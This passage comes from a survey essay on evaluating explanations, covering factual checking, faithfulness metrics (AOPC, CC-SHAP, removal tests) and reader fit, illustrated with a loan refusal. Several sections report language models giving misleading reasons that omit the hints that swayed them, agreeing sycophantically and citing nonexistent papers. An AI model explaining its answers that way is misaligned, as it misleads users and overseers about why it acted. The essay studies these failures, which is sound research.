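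The eight models judged between 9 and 14 of the 17 hypotheses correctly. Most accepted all 11 valid hypotheses, but none rejected more than three of the six invalid ones. Always answering "yes" would have given 11 correct answers, and five of the models got 12. The models also had to cite papers, and no more than 58% of any model's cited papers existed. The study is small and used older models, such as GPT-4o, but it shows how a tendency to agree can be mistaken for causal knowledge.

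Averaging also gives the causal claim too little weight. It is one of five claims in the Sydney answer, but the explanation fails without it. *CoVer* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a statement names the right source but asserts a false cause, and the checker must combine the two verdicts. Huang and colleagues are stricter and mark a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it is.

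### Disputed questions and faulty sources

It is unclear how the share of supported claims should count a claim on which the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four language models 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting" and were instructed not to pick a side in such cases, but they still picked one for 21 to 48% of the claims.

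One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of models classified the claim as refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the four models detected the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of these answers may have been reasonable.

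According to Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, most fact-checking systems rely on a single source of knowledge and ignore its disagreements with other sources. Their own system searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for evidence on both the claim and its negation.

A single source can contain contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title to 1492, the year he was born. In FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checkers, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with something else in Wikipedia. A checker's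 verdict on these claims depends on which article it finds first. A search for contradictions would also miss any error that conflicts with nothing else in Wikipedia.

### Sincerity

Grice's maxim of Quality concerns the speaker as well as the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives its general rule as "Try to make your contribution one that is true." A teacher who believes the Sydney answer and repeats it to a class is sincere but wrong. Someone who believes the Earth is flat may tell a child about the tilt of its axis as a joke, and so say something true without being sincere. A claim-by-claim check gives a text the same score whoever wrote it, so the score can't be used to distinguish a mistake from a lie. To judge sincerity, a researcher would need evidence of what the speaker believed at the time, such as their statements to other people.

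Checking citations comes closer to testing Grice's rule against saying things without enough evidence. However, a supporting passage shows that evidence exists, but not whether the writer relied on it.

According to the encyclopedia, Quality can also conflict with Quantity, the maxim of giving enough information. A speaker may have to choose between telling listeners less than they want to know and saying something without sufficient evidence. A factual score penalises only the second choice, so answering the question about Sydney with just "January is warm in Sydney" would score 100%.

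## Whether an explanation is true of the system it explains

A program can check a claim about the seasons against an encyclopedia, but no reference work records why a bank's model refused Mara's loan. In the United States, a creditor that refuses a loan must still tell the applicant the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If Mara's bank were American and its model had relied on her postcode, a letter citing her income would break this rule. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use such notices as a case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

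A reader of the letter cannot detect this error, because they can only judge whether the reason is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers should not grade explanations by comparing them with the reasons people consider correct, since a faithful explanation of a bad decision would then get a low grade. They also warn against trusting a model's explanations merely because its designers call it interpretable. For example, some researchers treated a language model's attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each word, as an explanation of its output, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

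Researchers therefore change something, usually the input, and observe whether the system responds as the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind such tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

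None of these always holds. For example, two pupils can reach the same answers by different methods, and a low income may matter to a bank only when the repayments are high.

### Removing the important features

Different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, as Dembinsky and colleagues note. The most common way to choose between them is to remove the supposedly most important features first and see how early the model's score falls. Wojciech Samek and colleagues turned this into a formula, the area over the perturbation curve:

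AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ (s(x) − s(x_k)), summed from k = 0 to k = L

Here s(x) is the model's score for the original input, x_k is the input without its k supposedly most important features, and L is the number of removal steps.

In the earlier SHAP example, the model gives Mara a 90% probability of refusal and an average applicant 40%. The probability is 70% for an applicant who shares only Mara's income and 50% for one who shares only her length of employment. Suppose the model also receives her postcode but ignores it. "Removing" a feature means replacing Mara's value with the average applicant's. One explanation ranks income first, then employment, then postcode, and a rival explanation reverses that order.

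| Features removed | Refusal, income first (%) | Fall (points) | Refusal, postcode first (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | | 35 | | 17.5 |

The faithful ranking scores twice as high. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two simpler measures for explanations that only name features. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when those features are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when *only* those features remain, and should be low. An explanation that names income has a comprehensiveness of 40 points and a sufficiency of 20, while one that names the postcode has 0 and 50.

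The two measures favour the same explanation in this example, but they can conflict. Suppose the model refuses everyone with a low income and everyone from certain postcodes, and Mara belongs to both groups. Replacing her income doesn't change the decision, because her postcode still leads to a refusal. Keeping her income and replacing everything else doesn't change it either, because her low income is enough for a refusal. An explanation that cites only her income therefore gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness and a perfect score for sufficiency.

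Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case with four features in which each of three metrics ranks a different explanation best. The third metric, infidelity, treats an attribution as a prediction of how much the score will fall when a feature is removed. It averages the squared errors of these predictions, so lower values are better.

| Top two features in the explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
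|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But if only its top two features remain, the model's score falls from 20 to 1.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. A list of important features could mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Each metric tests a different claim, so the right metric depends on how people will use the explanation. If Mara wants to know what to change before she applies again, she needs to know what the refusal depended on.

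### What replaces a removed feature

A model usually needs a value for every feature, so a researcher who removes one value has to substitute another. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. The official interpretation of the US rules gives the examples of comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those at or just above the passing score. If Mara's employment record is typical of all applicants but weak compared with those who passed, it is a reason for refusal only in the second of these comparisons.

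In images, there is often no natural replacement for a pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing pixels with noise, a single colour, local averages and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on the substitute.

They also proved that this can happen with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Setting each to zero in turn changes the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so the second looks more important. But the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to the first feature as when added to the second. Testing with zeros therefore favours attribution methods that multiply weight by value, while testing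 with noise favours methods that report the weight alone.

Some researchers instead start from a blank or blurred image and restore the most important pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that this "insertion" test ranked methods more consistently across 11 substitutes for the missing pixels. However, 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the model's training data, so the consistency is not evidence that the rankings are right. None of the usual substitutes both removed the information and left a natural-looking image. Picard and colleagues reduced this trade-off by generating a substitute for each model, but did not eliminate it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats removal scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as definitive measures.

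### High scores for bad explanations

According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Poppi and colleagues designed an obviously wrong attribution called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. A method can also score well because its designers optimised it for the metric. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the insertion and removal curves, and then measures the method's faithfulness with the same curves. This is a sensible way to find good explanations if the curves are a good measure of faithfulness, but the resulting score cannot show whether the curves are a good measure.

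Another check is whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods pass automatically because they are designed to add up. Passing is also weak evidence that the attributions are correct. In Mara's case they must total 50 points, and an explanation that gives all 50 to the irrelevant postcode would pass.

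### Whether the metrics agree

*M4*, by Li, Du and colleagues, compares five faithfulness metrics on the same explanations of image classifiers. The first is the average fall in the model's score when the most important parts of the image are removed first, as in Mara's example. The second is that fall minus the average fall when the least important parts are removed first. The third is infidelity. The fourth is the similarity between an explanation of one model and the average explanation across several models. For the fifth, Li and colleagues trained models on images with artificial patches that determined the correct label, then checked whether the explanations highlighted the patches.

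The table gives the correlations, with the sign of infidelity reversed so that a positive number always means agreement.

| | Removal difference | Cross-model similarity | Infidelity | Planted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Removal difference | | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Cross-model similarity | | | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| Infidelity | | | | −0.17 |

Removal difference, cross-model similarity and infidelity correlate moderately with one another. The other correlations are weak or close to zero. The two removal metrics correlate at only 0.29, although one is used to calculate the other. These figures combine results for different models, so they do not show how often two metrics would disagree about a single prediction.

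Results for one classifier suggest why the removal metrics differ. Removing pixels in random order scored 0.60 on the "most important first" metric, barely below the 0.63 of Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method. Destroying large parts of an image lowers the model's confidence whichever parts they are. Subtracting the drop in confidence for the least important parts corrects for this, and random order then scored 0.01, compared with 0.42 for Grad-CAM. With the correction, Grad-CAM also overtook integrated gradients, a method that had scored higher on the uncorrected metric.

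With planted patches, researchers know the right answer. On the same classifier, three attribution methods scored between 0.998 and 1, compared with about 0.08 for random explanations, so the test makes a useless method easy to identify but barely separates the competent ones. With cross-model similarity, a faithful explanation scores lower if the model relies on something unusual, such as a watermark, because the explanation will differ from the average.

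### Stable and wrong

Some stability metrics compare repeated runs on one case. The metric in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) averages the correlations between ten explanations of the same prediction. This instability is a clear defect because the model's decision has not changed between runs. If one run attributes the decision mainly to income and the next mainly to postcode, at least one of the explanations is misleading.

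Other metrics add a little random noise to the input. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score that is 1 if the explanation does not change at all and approaches 0 as it becomes more sensitive to noise. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) uses

R(x) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ D(E(x), E(x + δ_i))

where E(x) lists each feature's share of the total importance, δ_i is the noise in trial i, N is the number of trials, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, D runs from 0 to 1.

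R can be close to 1 even when an explanation has changed a lot. If noise shifts the shares of income and employment from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, R is 0.99. If noise reverses the original shares to 30% and 70%, R is still 0.88, even though employment becomes the main reason.

A method that gives every applicant the same explanation is perfectly stable but usually wrong. Less extreme methods have the same fault. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes an influential study in which many heat maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the model's internal settings. A map that looks the same for a trained model and a randomised one cannot contain much information about what the trained model learned. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that smoothing an explanation can also make it less sensitive without keeping it faithful.

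A faithful explanation may need to be unstable. If a bank's model applies different rules above and below an income of 2,000 euros, applicants just above and just below that line should receive different reasons. Stability and faithfulness are therefore best reported separately. The auditing framework measures them separately but combines them into a weighted "trust score". With equal weights, an explanation that is perfectly stable and completely unfaithful gets 0.5, the same as one that scores 0.5 on both.

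### Explanations in words

Language models explain their answers in sentences, either after answering or beforehand, by writing out their reasoning in a "chain of thought". Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to produce long chains of thought. If an explanation doesn't give features numerical scores, researchers cannot test it by removing the "top feature", so they change the input and check whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer.

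Pepa Atanasova and colleagues tested explanations by inserting words into the input. Suppose a language model approves an application that says "Mara works at a bakery" but refuses it when the text says "a small bakery". If its explanation for the refusal mentions only her income, it fails the test because it omits the word that changed the decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints instead, such as a user's suggestion that the answer was A. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 failed to acknowledge such influences and gave misleading reasons.

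Reasoning models have done better on some versions of this test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three of them (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. However, the experiment used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with various hints to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

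A single percentage for a model's faithfulness can therefore mislead, because it depends heavily on the mix of hints. The gap may arise because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, which gives the model something to discuss. A helpful hint may only confirm an answer the model would have reached anyway, in which case leaving out the hint is not unfaithful. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

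Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered a model's chain of thought by cutting it short, adding mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots. If the model gives the same answer despite a serious mistake in its reasoning, the reasoning apparently did not determine the answer, but this may be because the model did not need it. Someone who knows that 3! is 6 will say so even after reading a faulty calculation. METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful" in this sense. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites this argument.

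Checking whether an explanation mentions an influence is also difficult, because a search for the inserted word misses paraphrases. A person or another language model has to interpret the text instead.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raised the more basic objection that all these tests compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine the process that produced the answer. The tests therefore measure whether the model is consistent with itself. A model could use one mechanism to answer and an unrelated one to write explanations, and its outputs could still match. Similarly, a clerk who learns to predict the bank's decisions can write consistent letters without knowing how the bank's model works.

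Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight of the tests on 11 models and five tasks to see whether the tests agree. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, between 1% and 65% of the smallest Llama 2 model's explanations counted as faithful, depending on the test. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the 65% is for explanations written after the answer and the other figures are for chains of thought. But the results for chains of thought alone still ranged from 1% to 58%.

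GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored either 0% or 100% on every chain-of-thought test for that dataset. Its answers hardly responded to any change, so it passed the tests in which an unchanged answer counts as faithful and failed those in which it counts as unfaithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure called CC-SHAP, which examines how the model uses its input. It works as follows:

1. Use SHAP to calculate how much each input word contributes to the model's answer.
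2. Divide each contribution by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that the results are comparable shares.
3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the shares.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of shares. It is 1 if their proportions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

Suppose a language model decides on Mara's loan, and the words "income", "employment" and "postcode" have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the answer. In the explanation, their average shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The similarity is (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.46. The denominator needs only one sum of squares because both lists contain the same three numbers. The low score suggests that the model relied mainly on her income when deciding and on her postcode when explaining.

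CC-SHAP doesn't require anyone to edit inputs or interpret the explanation, and its results varied little between runs. It takes about four minutes per example. On the three tasks that Parcalabescu and Frank report in most detail, the average scores were between −0.21 and 0.35, so the models mostly used their input quite differently when answering and when explaining. GPT-2 had the highest average, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing.

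Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, though in a way that is closer to the model's workings. They consider similar input shares necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Similar shares are not sufficient because a model might refuse Mara because her income is low and then write that her income is ample, drawing on the same word both times. They may not be necessary either, since a faithful explanation may also need to restate facts that had little influence on the decision.

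Some scores have even less connection with how a model reached its answer. In one part of the faithfulness metric used in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model writes five questions based on its own explanation and then judges whether the explanation answers them, so a well-written fabrication could easily pass.

### Models whose reasons are known

Researchers can respond to the objection by testing the metrics on models whose reasons they already know. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this for feature attributions, using small handmade neural networks for which the correct attributions are known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does it for explanations in words, by changing the facts that language models have learned. For example, one copy of a model might be changed to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat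 her as a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation only if it comes from the first copy.

A good metric should score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often seven metrics did this, using two models and four tasks: fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. They tested CC-SHAP both on explanations written after the answer and on chains of thought.

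| Metric | Lowest and highest share correct | Results above 0.50 (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.35–0.90 | 5 |
| Predicting the output from the explanation | 0.01–0.08 | 0 |
| Inserting words | 0.00 | 0 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.29–0.75 | 2 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.27–0.82 | 4 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41–0.60 | 4 |
| Rewording the reasoning | 0.51–0.61 | 8 |
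| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.32–0.94 | 6 |

Rewording was the most reliable metric, but its advantage over chance was small and was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. Cutting the reasoning short was correct 75% of the time for one model and 42% for the other on the same fact-checking task. On multi-step reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance.

The figures near zero come mostly from ties. These two metrics produce coarse results, so the faithful and unfaithful explanations usually score the same, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The same happened when Zaman and Srivastava converted other metrics into yes-or-no tests. For one model on fact-checking, the result for cutting the reasoning short fell from 0.75 to 0.03. The low figures show that yes-or-no tests rarely distinguish two explanations. This is a serious limitation, but it is different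 from choosing the wrong explanation 97% of the time, because a metric that did that could be reversed and would then be useful.

The "known" reasons are not entirely certain either. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the models' beliefs by putting new facts in the prompt. To check that this worked, they tested whether the altered model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the new facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. CC-SHAP's best and worst results both come from the analogies, so neither is strong evidence about the metric. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote most of the explanations to fit the changes. When one of the models wrote its own explanations, the metrics generally did worse.

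These experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether faithfulness metrics for explanations in words are valid, and the metrics perform poorly. Sun also calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### What behaviour can settle

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is strongest against explanations that describe a thought process. Many explanations also make claims about behaviour, which a researcher can test without seeing inside the system. For example, Mara's letter implies that the bank's model would have approved her loan if her income had been higher. The bank can rerun the model with a higher income and everything else unchanged. If the model now approves the loan, the claim is correct for the income tested.

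If the model still refuses, either income played no part or something else was enough for a refusal by itself. The bank can then put Mara's income into an application that the model approved. If the model now refuses that application, a low income can cause a refusal, and the letter is incomplete but not baseless. The bank can also change only Mara's postcode. If the model then approves her, the letter omitted something the decision depended on. The US rules forbid a creditor to leave out a principal reason.

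A program can run all these tests without anyone rating the letter, but a person has to choose realistic replacement values. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because the model may respond differently to a change that nobody tried. The tests also cannot show whether a chain of thought describes the computation behind an answer. To find that out, researchers need evidence from inside the model or a model whose reasons they planted themselves.

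Jacovi and Goldberg call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn", since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For example, a bank could report how often correcting the factor cited for a refusal reversed the decision, separately for applicants near the threshold and far from it.

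## Fit with the reader's beliefs

A researcher needs access to Mara to check whether the bank's letter fits her beliefs, whereas checking whether it is faithful requires access to the bank's model. The letter fits Mara's expectation that banks look at income, but a former employee who knows that the model relies on postcodes would find the letter hard to believe. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, call this property "coherence" and define it as consistency with what the reader already knows about the domain. They consider it subjective and recommend measuring it by asking readers.

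### Explaining to a particular person

*Attribution in conversational context* (Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues, 1993) describes the police-report experiment that Miller cites. Earlier psychologists had mostly studied how people find causes when alone. Slugoski and colleagues argued that an everyday explanation answers someone's "why" question, so its form depends on the conversation.

Most events have several necessary conditions, and in both experiments by Slugoski and colleagues, speakers tended to cite one that the questioner did not know about. For example, if the questioner already knew about the attacker's character, the speaker would describe the circumstances of the fight. The researchers also measured "self-monitoring", or how closely people watch and adjust the way they come across. High self-monitors adapted their explanations no more than others did, and perhaps less.

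Speakers also adapt to what they think the listener cares about. *Telling what they want to know* reports that students tailored their explanations of mass murder cases to the researcher's supposed interests. Their questionnaire identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. In an experiment in *Communication context, explanation, and social judgment* (Todorov, Lalljee and Hirst, 2000), people explained a boy's violence differently to a strict listener and a permissive one.

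These experiments show what speakers choose to say, but not whether listeners prefer it. In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) asked people to rate explanations that cite a mechanism, a purpose or the category something belongs to. All three kinds were legitimate, but in three studies people rated an explanation more highly when it supported the inferences they needed for their current task. The same reader may therefore rate the same explanation differently when their task changes.

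### Which alternative the question has in mind

A "why" question usually has an unstated alternative. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, made such contrasts central to his account of explanation. If Mara asks the bank "Why did you refuse me?", she could mean at least three things:

| What Mara wants to know | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | Your income is too low for the repayments. |
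| Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour, who earns the same? | Your neighbour has been in the same job for longer. |
| Why did you refuse me this year but approve me last year? | We have tightened our rules since then. |

The clerk's letter answers only the first question. Mara's income may well have contributed to the refusal, but it cannot explain why the bank treated her differently from someone with the same income. A program could answer the second question by giving her application each of the neighbour's values in turn and rerunning the model, but someone would have to specify the neighbour as the comparison. If the program uses SHAP with an average applicant as the reference, it explains how Mara differs from that applicant, whether or not she asked about that.

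Even when the alternative is clear, not every cause is worth mentioning. In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986), Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people single out an abnormal condition, one that sets the event apart from the normal case. Their experiments showed that people's knowledge of the world affects which information they find informative, which in turn predicts the causes they choose. A loan officer expects a refusal when repayments would exceed half the applicant's income, so an explanation hardly needs to state that rule, but for a first-time applicant it may be the most useful part.

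### What readers reward in everyday explanations

In 2017, four psychologists studied which qualities make people call an explanation good. They took eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, and chose three answers to each. The 235 American participants each read one answer, rated how good an explanation it was, and then rated it on 20 other attributes. The table shows how strongly some of these ratings, and two features the researchers counted, correlated with judged quality across the 24 answers.

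| Feature | Correlation with judged quality |
|---|---|
| The parts fit together (internal coherence) | 0.82 |
| Well expressed | 0.79 |
| Has gaps | −0.65 |
| Number of separate root causes (counted) | 0.64 |
| Number of words (counted) | 0.60 |
| Complex | 0.49 |
| Fits what the reader already knows | 0.47 |

Whether participants thought the answer was true was also among the strongest predictors. Whether they found its evidence credible was not a significant predictor.

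Internal coherence mattered more than fit with prior knowledge, which no longer predicted quality once the analysis controlled for coherence. This does not show that a metric can safely ignore the reader, because about ten people read each answer and the researchers averaged their ratings before calculating the correlations. An answer that fitted the beliefs of five readers and offended the other five would have received a middling score for both fit and quality. The study therefore cannot establish whether individual readers preferred answers that fitted their own beliefs. With only 24 answers, the measured correlation was 0.47, but the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. And because participants judged overall quality first, a good impression may have raised their other ratings.

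The preference for complexity contradicts the findings about Cheryl and the alien diseases, so the psychologists tested it in a second experiment. Ninety people read answers to six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and some couples could afford the fines. A third combined the two. Across the six questions, 75 of the 90 participants gave the combined answers a higher average rating than the separate ones. The combined answers were also longer, which may account for part of the preference.

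In Lombrozo's experiments, a disease always produced its symptoms, so one disease could fully account for them. In everyday cases, a single cause rarely makes the outcome certain, and each further cause makes it seem more inevitable. A metric that rewards explanations for citing few causes may therefore match people's judgements about alien diseases but not about population growth. The participants also seem to have accepted the causes without checking them. One explanation of China's growth cited a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

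### The picture that a reader forms

Fit with prior beliefs concerns what readers bring to an explanation, whereas Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, focus on what readers take away from it. In their view, an explanation of a system succeeds if it gives the reader a coherent picture of that system. A picture is coherent if the reader later sees nothing in the system's behavior that contradicts it. If a contradiction appears, the reader can revise the picture and test it again, so explaining is ideally an exchange with several rounds.

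Their example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris covered its camera, so its software classified a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign. The car then hit a hidden bump at 50 km/h and left the road. A complete explanation of such an event has four parts:

- what the system internally represented (a speed limit of 50 km/h)
- what caused that representation (the sign, the camera and the debris)
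- external causes, which affected the outcome but not the representation (the bump)
- a contrast case (with a clean camera, the car would have driven at 20 km/h)

Readers use their own knowledge to fill in any missing part of an explanation, and may guess wrong. Jacovi and colleagues examined several common types of AI explanation and found that each omitted at least one part. Feature attribution, for example, identifies the part of the input that mattered, but not how the system represented it.

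One of their cases is a program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It classifies "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights the word "Mexican". A reader could take the word as the name of a country or as a kind of food. Suppose Ines has read about programs that treat nationalities differently, and concludes that this one favours anything Mexican. Omar knows that the program learned from restaurant reviews, and concludes that it favours Mexican food. They then predict how it will classify two new reviews, neither of which contains any other clue to its tone:

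| New review | Ines expects "Mexican" to | Omar expects "Mexican" to |
|---|---|---|
| "We ordered the Mexican platter." | make it positive | make it positive |
| "Our Mexican waiter brought the bill." | make it positive | have no effect |

Ines concludes that the program is biased about people, and Omar concludes that it is not. The highlighted word is compatible with both conclusions. If deleting "Mexican" from the second review does not change the program's output, the explanation has misled Ines but not Omar. Any automatic score based on the highlighting alone is the same for both of them.

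Jacovi and colleagues describe several existing metrics as partial tests of this kind of coherence. For example, metrics of stability across similar cases substitute the explanation for the reader's picture, which assumes that every reader understands the explanation the same way. Simulatability tests the picture itself, because a reader's wrong prediction reveals a contradiction, though not necessarily which belief caused it.

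Jacovi and colleagues' definition does not require the explanation to be faithful. They argue that nobody can prove an explanation completely correct, so people must accept it once a sufficient search has found no contradiction. How much searching is sufficient depends on the use, and they leave that to society and regulators. This is a weakness for someone like Mara, who sees only one refusal. Almost any description of the bank's model is compatible with that refusal, so a false explanation could count as successful because she cannot test it. Jacovi and colleagues also worked with imagined readers, so their cases show how explanations can mislead, but not how often they do.

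### A score without the reader

The general argument against measuring fit without information about the reader can be put in three steps:

1. How well an explanation fits a reader's beliefs depends on both the explanation and those beliefs.
2. Readers with different beliefs can therefore differ in how well the same explanation fits them.
3. A metric that receives only the explanation and the system gives one score for all readers, so it must be wrong for some of them.

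*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) provides evidence for the second step. Participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They considered the study sound when its result agreed with their prior beliefs, and criticised the identical study when it did not.

Even a more sophisticated metric, such as one that uses a better language model, cannot recover beliefs that nobody has given it and that the text does not reveal. The same limit applies to judging whether a cause is worth mentioning and whether an explanation is relevant, since the alternative Mara has in mind is not in the letter.

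However, a metric that ignores the reader may still be a good approximation when readers largely agree. Suppose half of the variance in ratings of fit comes from differences between explanations that all readers see alike, and half from readers reacting differently to the same explanation. Even a perfect metric of this kind could then have a correlation of at most √0.5, or 0.71, with individual ratings. If a researcher first averages the ratings of ten readers, the variance from their individual differences shrinks to a tenth, and the highest possible correlation rises to √(1 / 1.1), or 0.95. A metric can therefore correlate strongly with average ratings and still predict poorly whether a letter will make sense to Mara.

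There are three obvious ways to supply the missing beliefs. The cheapest is to compare explanations with experts' annotations. For example, doctors could mark the parts of an X-ray they consider important, and a program could measure how much of an explanation's heat map overlaps those marks. This measures fit with the doctors' beliefs, so it is useful if the explanation is for doctors with similar training, but a patient may not know why the marked region matters.

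The second is to check agreement with established domain knowledge, such as a textbook or a database. This comes closer to measuring factual truth than fit with the reader's beliefs. For example, a reader may believe that January is warm in Sydney because the Earth is then closest to the Sun. The correct explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, would get the highest score because it agrees with an encyclopedia, even though it contradicts the reader's belief. Such a metric would also penalise an explanation that reports a real discovery.

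The third is to build an explicit model of the reader, which does answer the argument. Before sending the letter, the bank could ask Mara what she thinks affects loan decisions and store her answers as statements. A natural language inference model could then check the letter against them. "We refused the loan because your income is too low" is compatible with Mara's belief that "Banks consider income" but contradicts the former employee's belief that "This model ignores income". The score would differ between the two readers, as it should. The metric would also count as automatic, because Mara described her beliefs but did not judge the letter.

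The difficulty is then getting the beliefs right. If a score depends on five beliefs and the program independently has a 90% chance of being right about each, it has only a 59% chance of being right about all five (0.9⁵). Beliefs also change as people read, so a profile from last month may be out of date. Jacovi and colleagues note that researchers often describe readers only by their familiarity with AI or their expertise in the task. A program cannot infer from the label "novice" whether Mara expects banks to consider postcodes. Some researchers instead give an LLM judge a persona, which replaces the reader's beliefs with the model's guesses about them.

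### Irrelevant neuroscience

Even a perfect prediction of a reader's approval would not show that an explanation is true, or that it explains anything. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. Participants read about 18 psychological findings and rated an explanation of each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it.

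The good explanation of the curse of knowledge was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge others' knowledge than when they judge their own, which only restates the finding. Some participants read versions that added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, although this did not help explain the finding.

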